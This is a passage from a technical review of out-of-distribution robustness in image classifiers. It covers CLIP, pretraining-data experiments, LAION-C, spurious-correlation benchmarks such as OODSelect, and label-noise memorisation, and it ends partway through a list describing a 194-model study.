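The averaged model beat both zero-shot CLIP and the fully fine-tuned model on ImageNet and in mean accuracy on the shifted tests, but it kept only part of zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, zero-shot CLIP is about 6 points above the line for ordinary classifiers, the averaged model is about 2 points above it, and the fully fine-tuned model is on it.

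Accuracy stays high all along the straight path between the zero-shot network's weights and those of the network fine-tuned from it. This is surprising, because averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points gives a network that does no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues found a clearer explanation for the case in which only the last layer changes, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet pictures and the zero-shot model is more confident on most shifted ones, so each tends to determine the averaged prediction where it is more accurate.

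Beyond ImageNet, an equal average raised accuracy under shift, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, by 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife photographs, about 2 on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 tests, and 9 and 23 on two sets of video frames. Accuracy on the reference data never fell by more than 0.3 points. The fine-tuned version of BASIC gained over 7 points on the ImageNet shifts.

The same experiments show that developers who check only ImageNet accuracy when choosing a learning rate can lose robustness without noticing. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy on the shifted tests differed by as much as 8 points.

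### A comparison of 326 models

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 publicly available image models on nine properties, including three kinds of robustness. They measured OOD robustness on ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and three sets of images altered to show unusual textures, only edges or only silhouettes. They divided accuracy on each set by ordinary ImageNet accuracy and combined the five ratios into one score.

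Image-text models were strongly robust to these changes of style, so CLIP's original advantage holds in a much larger collection and partly on other tests. Adversarial training also raised OOD robustness but significantly lowered ordinary accuracy. Models with *self-supervised* pretraining, which needs no human labels, were worse than conventionally trained ones in most respects but more robust, even when researchers trained only a final layer on ImageNet.

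Dividing by ImageNet accuracy does not remove its influence on the score. AlexNet kept 78% of its accuracy on ImageNetV2 and the much more accurate PNASNet kept 87%, although both lie close to the same line. A model may therefore have a higher ratio because it is generally better, even if it has no effective robustness.

Hesse and colleagues also conclude that the size of the training dataset is "a major driver" of most of the properties they measured. Their main evidence is a comparison of models trained on ImageNet with models trained on ImageNet-21k. The larger dataset improved nearly everything, although Transformers became less robust to adversarial attacks. But ImageNet-21k has about 20 times as many categories and 10 times as many images, so the improvement could come from the variety of the data as easily as from the amount.

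## Experiments that vary the pretraining data

CLIP's scores alone can't show whether it learned to recognise objects in any medium or simply trained on many sketches and paintings. Several groups therefore trained new models and controlled what went into the training data.

### Captions or images

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, started from five features of CLIP that might explain its robustness:

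- the number of training images
- the kind of images, or training distribution
- the captions in the training data
- the captions that pose the question at test time, such as "a photo of a dog"
- the contrastive loss, CLIP's objective of matching images with their captions

They ruled out the number of images as an explanation by citing the results of Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues with smaller training sets, without running a new experiment. This argument applies only to changes in the amount of data from one source, because adding images from a new source also changes the distribution.

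Testing the effect of the captions required a set of images with both category labels and natural captions, and no suitable one existed. But many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, where users had given them titles, descriptions and tags, and an older release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to recover the original text for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. For 94% of those images, the text includes the name of the category.

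They then trained a small CLIP model on the images and text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same images and their labels. On most natural shifts, both kinds of model followed about the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. The captions were also less useful than labels. The CLIP model reached 31.5% on ImageNet when trained with full captions, but 50.5% when each caption was only "A photo of a" and the category name, close to the classifier's 48.7%. Using the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

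The reverse experiment started with YFCC-15M, a collection of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images that does make CLIP robust. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on the images alone, then used the captions only to assign crude labels. For example, they labeled an image "church" if its caption included "church" and no other category name. This labeled 11% of the images. The resulting classifier had about the same effective robustness as a CLIP model trained on all the captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

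The last two candidates, test-time captions and the contrastive loss, did no better. Over a hundred variations of the captions, some padded with random words, increased effective robustness only when they substantially reduced accuracy. Mixing random guesses into a model's predictions has the same effect. Networks pretrained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness.

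The remaining explanation is the training distribution. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers train on varied images that nobody has labeled. But ruling out the other explanations doesn't show which property of the images helps. It could be their variety, or the resemblance of some of them to the tests.

### Six sources of images

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on image-caption pairs from six sources: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and two collections from the wider web, LAION and Conceptual Captions. Each source supplied 5 to 15 million pairs.

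No source was best on every test set. On ImageNetV2, all six produced the same line. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, and the Reddit images gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual scenes and poses. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sculptures, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest. Wikipedia's careful curation did not necessarily make it better for robustness than sources with hardly any filtering.

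Models trained on a mixture of two sources were less robust than models trained on the better source alone, which suggests that variety itself doesn't make models robust. Models trained on 7.5 million Flickr images and 7.5 million LAION images fell on a line between those for 15 million images from either source, and the line moved smoothly from one to the other as the proportions changed. Combining all 30 million images didn't improve robustness, since the models stayed on almost the same line as the half-sized mixture. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, also gave an in-between result.

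Each source seems to help with particular shifts, and adding a less relevant source dilutes the benefit, which is evidence against the idea that breadth improves robustness in general. A developer who does not know which shift to expect may still prefer a mixture, because each source, used alone, did badly on at least one shift. The experiments used much less data than the 400 million image-text pairs CLIP was trained on.

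### Two kinds of familiar data

These comparisons all measure effective robustness against ImageNet accuracy. Shi and colleagues objected that ImageNet is in-distribution only for models trained on it. For a model trained on Flickr or LAION, the ImageNet test is itself a mild shift. This shift lowers the model's ImageNet accuracy and therefore the OOD accuracy that the line predicts, so the model appears above the line even if it is not unusually robust.

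They therefore built additional in-distribution tests from YFCC and LAION, using captions to assign the labels, and replaced the line with a plane:

logit(acc_OOD) = w₁ · logit(acc_ImageNet) + w₂ · logit(acc_LAION) + b

Here w₁, w₂ and b are fitted constants. Effective robustness is now a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy predicted from both scores together. Across four shifted tests, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00 for models trained on LAION. It fell from 2.59 points to 0.77 for models trained on YFCC, with a YFCC test in place of the LAION one.

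Shi and colleagues fitted the plane partly to the LAION models themselves, so those models' average of zero is weaker evidence than the quality of the fit. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation among 107 models, and the two accuracies together explained 98%. For OpenCLIP models not used in the fit, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

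However, the method may remove some of the advantage that needs explaining. LAION contains many drawings and paintings, so a LAION test set probably does too, and a model's score on it partly measures skill with drawings. Shi and colleagues also assume that their two familiar tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted ones, which is doubtful for sketches. The method requires knowing a model's training data, so it can't give a definite answer for OpenAI's own CLIP. Controlling for the LAION score also changes only the accuracy one should expect from a model on sketches, not its measured accuracy.

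### Removing near-copies and removing a style

A more direct test is to remove the suspect images and retrain. A research group in Tübingen did this twice and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt to test whether CLIP generalizes well mainly because its training images resemble the test images. It used about 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates, plus ImageNet's training images, and measured the similarity of two images by comparing their CLIP vectors. There was good reason to suspect that similarity mattered, because LAION contained near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch test images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also right on 69% of the sketches that had a copy in the training data, but on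 only 35% of those with nothing similar.

For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that picture was. This left LAION with no closer match to any test image than ImageNet had. For ImageNet Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million images, or about 4%.

Removing the close matches from the pretraining data lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14%, so the close matches accounted for only about 5 of CLIP's 36 points of advantage. On ImageNet-R, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP had learned features that generalize because of the scale and diversity of its data.

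*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed a whole style from the training data. An annotator sorted 19,000 random LAION images into photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) and ambiguous cases, mainly by whether fine texture was still visible. The researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of these and applied them with strict settings to the rest of LAION, which yielded 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because some rendition tests contained photographs.

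They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each, with different proportions of renditions. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
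| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. Training on more photographs didn't close this gap. On most rendition tests, the model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as one trained on a random LAION sample, at every dataset size from 4 to 57 million images.

The two experiments gave different results because they removed different images. Deleting everything that closely resembles a particular sketch of a dog leaves less similar sketches of dogs, along with sketches of cats and chairs. When the researchers ran their new classifiers on the 2023 training data, they found that at least 6.4% of the images, some 11 million, were still renditions. The 2023 model had therefore learned from millions of drawings, while the 2024 model had learned from almost none. CLIP seems to need drawings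 in its training data to do well on drawings, but they do not have to closely resemble the ones in the test.

In their 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the objects in the photographs to those in the renditions, so part of the difference may come from missing objects rather than missing styles. With strict settings, their classifiers also left 64% of LAION unsorted, and nobody knows how much those images contribute.

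The experiment is also much less informative about shifts between photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs had about as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so drawings can't explain CLIP's advantage on those tests. That advantage might come from web photographs that share the tests' odd angles and backgrounds, or from something more general. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing such photographs, which are harder for a classifier to identify than drawings.

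### Distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers can also invent test conditions that the training data never contained, instead of removing existing ones from it. The distortions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to web-trained models, because the web is full of blurry and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) therefore introduces six stranger distortions, each at five strengths. *Mosaic* replaces each tile of an image with another picture of similar colour. *Vertical lines* redraws the image in short strokes, and *glitch* displaces strips of it and shifts the colours. *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares. *Geometric shapes* and *stickers* cover the object with clutter.

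The test has 131,040 images in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. Nineteen people took a version of it in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category.

| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitch | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
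| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best single model, from the EVA family, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. People averaged 47.0%. The best human score was 55.2%, which must combine several people's best results because each participant saw only two of the distortions. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

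Li and colleagues describe a shift "from humans outperforming models to models outperforming humans", which doesn't fit the expectation that machines fail on unfamiliar images while people cope. The models did lose a lot of accuracy. One large CLIP-based model scored 99.8% on undistorted images and 57.3% on distorted images in the same 16 categories. But people found the distorted images hard too, so a large drop doesn't by itself show that a model is failing in a way people don't.

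How the models succeeded is less clear. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then take a shortcut by relying on the background. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's. The EVA models were pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, which may have prepared them for stickers and shapes even if no training image contained either.

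The distortions in LAION-C are probably rare in web data, but the evidence is indirect. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40. Li and colleagues also argue that LAION-C must be less familiar to models because they do worse on it. This is weak support, since a test can be hard for other reasons.

Their scores allow a rough check of how much model size and web data contribute. Of two CLIP-based models pretrained on the same two billion LAION images, the smaller scored 36.4% and the larger 57.3%. In another family of networks pretrained on those images, the smaller model scored 42.3% and the larger 54.8%. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 3 points in the first pair and 1 point in the second. Size therefore seems to help even with distortions that the training data hardly cover, though the paired models also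 differ in details such as how finely they divide an image.

Web data did not clearly help. Both of the smaller models scored below the 47.1% reached by a network of similar size pretrained on ImageNet-21k, although LAION supplied more than a hundred times as many images. The three networks differ in design and training recipe, so this is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with web data helping mainly with conditions that are common on the web.

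### Images the model already represents well

Researchers can also study coverage by dividing the test images and keeping the training data fixed. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, did this for five collections that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had used. They fine-tuned a pretrained OpenCLIP model and, as in the earlier study, tested it on a source held back from training.

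Before any fine-tuning, Teterwak and colleagues gave each test image an alignment score, the similarity between its vector and that of its correct caption. Images that scored below 0.15 were often mislabeled, and those above 0.4 often contained the object's name as text, so the researchers discarded both groups. They classed the remaining images as well represented if they scored above 0.21 and poorly represented if they scored below it.

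| Model | Well represented | Poorly represented |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Model also trained on the test's source | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood, a fine-tuning method that keeps the model close to its pretrained state, scored 28 points lower on poorly represented images than on well represented ones. A model trained on the test's own source also scored 15 points lower, so about half of CLIPood's drop reflects harder images, many of which show a small object. CLIPood trailed that model by 6 points on well represented images and by 19 on poorly represented ones.

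Teterwak and colleagues concluded that current methods exploit pretraining and mostly fail to learn new features that generalize. Their results don't fully support this. CLIPood improved on the pretrained model by 6 points on images where that model already did well and by 9 points where it did badly. The second group had more room for improvement, but fine-tuning on other sources clearly taught the model something about those images.

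The alignment score is also an odd measure of coverage. It measures how well the pretrained model matches an image to the right answer, which is close to measuring whether the model already classifies the image correctly, so it is not very surprising that the score predicts accuracy. Similarity to the nearest LAION image, a more direct measure of what the training data contained, only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. How well the model represents an image may not reflect how many similar images are on the web.

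### Is coverage generalization?

Critics argue that CLIP's scores reflect the coverage of its training data rather than generalization, because a model trained on millions of drawings faces no shift when it classifies another one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues take much the same view in their 2024 paper, writing that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

A defender of broad pretraining can accept this and still argue that it matters little. If the training data cover nearly every condition a system will meet, its users will rarely see a distribution shift, whatever we call the ability behind the scores.

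The critics are largely right about drawings. If models are robust only to the kinds of images their training data cover, CLIP's gain should vanish when the matching data are removed, and most of it did. Covering the distortions in training was also by far the most effective remedy on LAION-C. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on distorted training images, its accuracy on the vertical-lines distortion rose from 51% to 94%.

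Renditions in the training data account for most of the gain, but not all of it. The model trained only on photographs still classified 17.8% of renditions correctly, while random guessing among the hundreds of categories would give less than 1%. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Some of what a network learns from photographs of dogs evidently carries over to drawings of dogs. This counts against the claim that these systems learn only the surface of their training data.

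Whether CLIP generalized in the 2023 experiment depends on what counts as coverage. It kept 45% accuracy on sketches without close matches in its pretraining data, so it generalized if only close matches count, but mostly did not if any drawing counts. Someone who has seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs can recognise a sketch of a dog, and most people would call that generalization. Neither experiment tested this ability in CLIP, because neither removed the sketches of dogs while keeping the other sketches. Doing so would test the critics' claim more fairly than removing every drawing, which tests the model on a style it has hardly ever encountered.

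The defender's answer holds up well for kinds of images that are common in the pretraining data. Clear renditions make up only about 8 to 14% of LAION, but that was enough to raise accuracy on renditions to the level of accuracy on photographs. Teterwak and colleagues used five image collections, which include product pictures, clip art and sketches. In four of them, CLIPood averaged 90.0% on well represented images, compared with 90.4% for the model trained on images from the same source as the test.

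The answer does not hold for the fifth collection, which consists of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. CLIPood scored 63.5% on the well represented images, against 93.4% for the model trained on data from the test's source. On the poorly represented images, it scored 19.9%, against 83.2%. Web data presumably contain few night-time photographs of half-hidden animals. Satellite images and tissue slides from a new hospital are similar cases, and they are closer than paintings of bananas to what organisations use specialised classifiers for.

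It is therefore unknown whether wide coverage removes most of the shifts met in practice. Researchers pick benchmarks because they are interesting or difficult, and none of these studies sampled the shifts that working systems encounter. The wildlife figures suggest that most of the loss disappears if developers can collect examples from the place where they will use the model. When the change comes later, as with a new scanner or camera site, they have to rely on what the model can carry over from other data.

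## Tests aimed at spurious correlations

A model can rely entirely on a shortcut and still have no robustness gap. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs in its data also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue.

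Suppose 80% of the images of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which is used to treat the condition, both at the hospital that supplied the training data and at a new one. A model that detects only tubes finds 80% of cases at either hospital. A model that detects the collapse itself finds 75% of cases, treated or not, so it scores lower at both. On a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, the two models lie on a rising line. But among untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis, the tube detector finds no cases and the other model still finds 75%.

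Average performance at the new hospital doesn't reveal the model's reliance on a shortcut, because the shortcut works for most patients there too. Researchers can measure that reliance only with data on which the shortcut fails.

### When a shift exposes a shortcut

The Gaussian model behind the linear pattern needs only a small change to show when that happens. Suppose a classifier adds up two features. One marks the right class under all conditions, and the other is a cue that may not. In training both are equally strong and equally noisy. If the classifier gives the reliable feature a weight of 1 and the cue a weight of w, its accuracy is

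probit(accuracy) = (1 + s·w) / √(1 + w²)

Here s is the strength of the cue in the data. It is 1 in training, 0 if the cue becomes useless and −1 if it reverses.

| Weight on the cue | ID accuracy | Cue at half strength | Cue useless | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

When the cue keeps half its strength, both classifiers that use it still beat the one that ignores it, so a test with this shift would reward the shortcut. Once the cue is useless or reversed, the order flips, and the classifier with the highest ID accuracy has the lowest OOD accuracy.

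An early workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a shift can expose a shortcut if the misleading correlation reverses in the new data or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, develop this condition into a check on existing benchmarks. Under their conditions, ID and OOD accuracy should not be strongly positively correlated. If they are, the shift did not disrupt the misleading correlation enough, and they call the benchmark *misspecified* as a test of spurious correlations.

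They applied the check to datasets from two standard collections, DomainBed and WILDS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled DomainBed, and WILDS includes satellite, wildlife and tumour images. Most of the benchmarks failed because models tested on them showed the usual linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

This suggests a different reading of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result that ordinary training did as well as algorithms designed to find features that hold everywhere. Such algorithms give up cues that help in training, so they can't outperform ordinary training on a test where those cues still help. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a simulated regression in which a model that used all features beat one that used only the causal feature until the test data reversed the link between the other features and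 the answer. The same paper reports that this link barely changed in real datasets that earlier researchers had examined.

A line means that the test penalised shortcuts too little to be a good test of them. A test without a line isn't necessarily good, because noisy OOD scores can also make the trend disappear, as may partly have happened with the tumour images.

Whether "misspecified" applies also depends on the purpose. If most naturally occurring shifts leave the cues largely intact, shortcuts do less harm on average than critics feared, but that leaves open who is harmed when a cue does fail.

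### Searching for images on which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such failures inside benchmarks that show the usual line. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data and record each one's ID accuracy on the probit scale.
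2. Run every model on every OOD image and enter the results in a large table, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each mistake.
3. Fix a number S and search for the S images on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy.
4. Compute the correlation on those images again, using models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

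corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD on the weighted images) + λ · (S − Σ s_j)²

The second term penalises selections whose weights don't add up to S. An image lowers the correlation if weaker models tend to get it right and stronger ones tend to get it wrong.

The table shows the largest subset on which the researchers found a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The percentages follow from the counts.

| Dataset | Shift | OOD examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
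|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | A new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Demographic groups mentioned | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | A new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs) | A different photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | A new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | A new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
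| PACS (objects) | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The most dramatic result came from chest X-rays, which models had to classify as normal or abnormal. ID and OOD accuracy had the usual positive correlation (0.86) across the whole OOD set, but the correlation was −0.60 on the chosen 55,000 images.

Three quarters of a dataset can trend downward while the whole trends upward, because a correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep it is. For example, accuracy on the chosen images might fall from 71% for a weak model to 69% for a strong one, while accuracy on the rest rises from 60% to 90%. Overall accuracy would then rise from about 68% to 74%. A correlation of −0.60 is therefore compatible with a small loss on the chosen images, but it does mean that the patients in that subset did not benefit from improvements in ID accuracy.

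On the wildlife images, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 chosen by OODSelect. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. The images OODSelect left out looked like the training data, such as bobcats centered in the frame in daylight.

### Are the subsets an artefact of the search?

A serious objection to OODSelect is that, with 71,433 images to choose from, one can find a subset that supports almost any claim about a fixed group of models. The main reply is step 4, in which the reversal persisted when separate models classified the same images. It would have vanished if the search had merely exploited quirks in the first models' answers. Models of the same design might share quirks, so the researchers also ran the search on some families of networks and the check on others, such as ResNets and Vision Transformers. The correlations changed in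 strength, but the conclusion held.

Two comparisons make the reply more convincing. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation of the full data. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect did not just collect hard images. The OODSelect subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than expected by chance, although the researchers searched for each separately. The small result on PACS suggests that the method can't produce a large reversal on every dataset.

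These checks show that the reversal is a stable property of the images and of this kind of model, but not that shortcuts cause it. Wrong labels could have a similar effect, because a better model will more often give the correct answer and be marked wrong. A minority of such images could reverse the average trend in a large subset. The comparison with the most misclassified images only partly rules this out, since the models disagree on some mislabeled images.

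Medical records partly show what the X-ray subset contains. Healthy patients were about as common in it as in the full data (39% and 38%), but a category of lung-lining conditions was more common (68% against 61%). The subset also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. Most of the other datasets have no such records. The researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the chosen images, and some of the answers were implausible, such as "x-ray or radiographic" for a collection of everyday photographs. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe these results as unreliable and point out that networks may use features that people can't see.

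Researchers also disagree about what counts as spurious. The same paper attributes to Wenzel and colleagues the view that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on average in new data. The opposing argument is that averages hide harm to particular groups. Both positions can be right about the chest tube, because relying on it can improve a model's overall score at a hospital while endangering untreated patients.

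The models in these experiments were small by current standards. The image models were standard networks, with or without pretraining on data such as ImageNet, and the text models ranged from BERT to GPT-2. When the researchers tested zero-shot image-text models on the chosen subsets, subset accuracy correlated positively with ID accuracy in all five image tasks, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tumour images.

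They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. Image-text models weren't trained on the ID data, so both sets may be equally new to them, or equally familiar if both were on the web. The search also picked images that ordinary classifiers get wrong, and image-text models may fail on different ones. Testing this would require running the search on a large collection of image-text models. Still, the positive correlations are some evidence against wrong labels being the main explanation, at least for the photographs, because wrong labels should have penalised the better image-text models too.

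### Longer training and noisier labels

OOD performance can also fall as ID performance rises on a complete OOD set. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) used ten networks that the creators of the tumour dataset had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network, ten times, and recorded the result after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. To get more varied models, they also trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty on layers that relied on the same features, which gave another 24,000.

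Training the last layer for longer slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital for nearly all of the ten networks. The pattern was clearer in the larger set. OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

Earlier researchers missed this because of the models they compared. The ten networks differ so much in accuracy at the new hospital that pooling them hides the trend within each one. When Teney and colleagues pooled them and kept only models trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy and widely scattered OOD accuracy. Comparing many network designs does not solve the problem, since different designs often fail in similar ways.

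Four of five further datasets also showed inverse correlations. In one, a small BERT model sorted abstracts of research papers from one period, and then from another, into 172 subjects. Another, Waterbirds, has pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and the usual pairing of bird and background reverses in the test. The result on research papers is stronger evidence than the unsurprising one on Waterbirds, because only the Waterbirds shift was designed to defeat a shortcut.

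Developers who choose the model with the best ID accuracy may discard the one that works best on OOD data. The results are less informative about scale, because Teney and colleagues varied the length and method of training rather than model size. Their results do show that changing how a model is trained on fixed data can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy, so the two do not always rise together.

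Sanyal and colleagues identified a combination of conditions under which this happens. In one experiment, networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Each digit's colour was correlated with its label, and some of the training labels were wrong. The networks trained until they reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. The test data had correct labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were wrong.

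They repeated this on satellite images, with a spurious link between world region and category and a 50% chance of label noise for each training image. Among more than 400 fine-tuned networks, those that had memorised the noisy labels showed a negative correlation. The correlation was positive without label noise, and weaker but still positive for networks that trained on noisy labels without memorising them. The spurious cue alone did not make the correlation negative in either experiment.

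Their theorem explains the role of memorisation. A linear classifier can fit a wrong label only by giving some weight to features that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose it uses k such features, each with a weight between τ and M in size. If the shift pushes these features against the classifier with average strength γ, then for an example that the classifier got right,

P(wrong after the shift) ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ),  Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

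C is the highest score the classifier gives to any example of the class, and σ measures how random the shift is. The bound applies when C is no larger than τγk, the least that the shift subtracts from the score on average. If C is 5 and τγ is 0.02, then 1,000 irrelevant features subtract at least 20 on average, easily enough to reverse the answer. With 100 features the minimum is only 2, so the bound does not apply. Many individually harmless weights can thus add up to a large error.

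More data can lower OOD accuracy when a fixed share of the labels is wrong, because a larger dataset then contains more wrong labels and the classifier uses more irrelevant features to memorise them. In simulations with a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues found that adding data with noisy labels raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, while adding data with clean labels did not lower OOD accuracy.

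The result on dataset size may not apply to web-scale training, even though web captions are full of errors, because it comes from simulated data and depends on complete memorisation, which developers of web-scale models do not normally aim for. The theorem also assumes that the shift moves inputs in a direction that works against the classifier. In the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, a random shift in many dimensions hardly does this. Sanyal and colleagues reply that even a slight misalignment between the shift and the classifier is enough when there are many irrelevant features.

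### CLIP and animals in unusual places

CounterAnimal is a set of photographs designed to find weaknesses in CLIP. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as covering 45 kinds of animal that are also ImageNet categories, and as separating pictures with a common background from pictures with an uncommon one, such as a polar bear on grass. Zero-shot CLIP models classified the pictures with common backgrounds well and did significantly worse on the others. For one of the smaller CLIP models, *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports accuracy of 83.5% on common backgrounds and 68.0% on uncommon ones, a gap of 15.5 points.

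It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the background, because the two groups show different individual animals, which may also differ in size, pose or lighting. When the same model received only the part of the picture with the animal, it scored 81.6% on the common group and 68.4% on the uncommon one. Removing the backgrounds therefore narrowed the gap by only about 2 points, to 13.2. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause of the gaps that CLIP models show on this dataset.

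Waterbirds allows a cleaner comparison because its creators placed the same birds on different backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on it. Accuracy on water birds was 88.3% over water and 70.1% over land. For land birds it was 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water. CLIP therefore uses the background, and its accuracy fell by 9 to 18 points when the background didn't match the bird. The paper's modified model, CLIPpy, depended less on the background despite training on 12 million image-text pairs instead of 400 million. The change in method thus reduced reliance on the background more than a much larger dataset did.

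More relevant data also seem to help. On CounterAnimal, BioCLIP, a CLIP-type model for pictures of living things, scored 82.5% on common backgrounds and 78.4% on uncommon ones. This gap of about 4 points is roughly a quarter of the smaller CLIP model's, although the two models were almost equally accurate on common backgrounds. BioCLIP was far worse than CLIP on general ImageNet-style photographs, so its robustness does not extend beyond pictures of living things.

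### 194 image-text models

Comparing a few models can't separate the effects of model size and training data. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public image-text models of 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Their 24 training datasets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. All the models worked zero-shot on three tests:

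- ImageNet, as a measure of general accuracy.
- CelebA, where the model has to tell whether a celebrity has blonde hair. Gender is a misleading cue, and blonde men are the rarest group.
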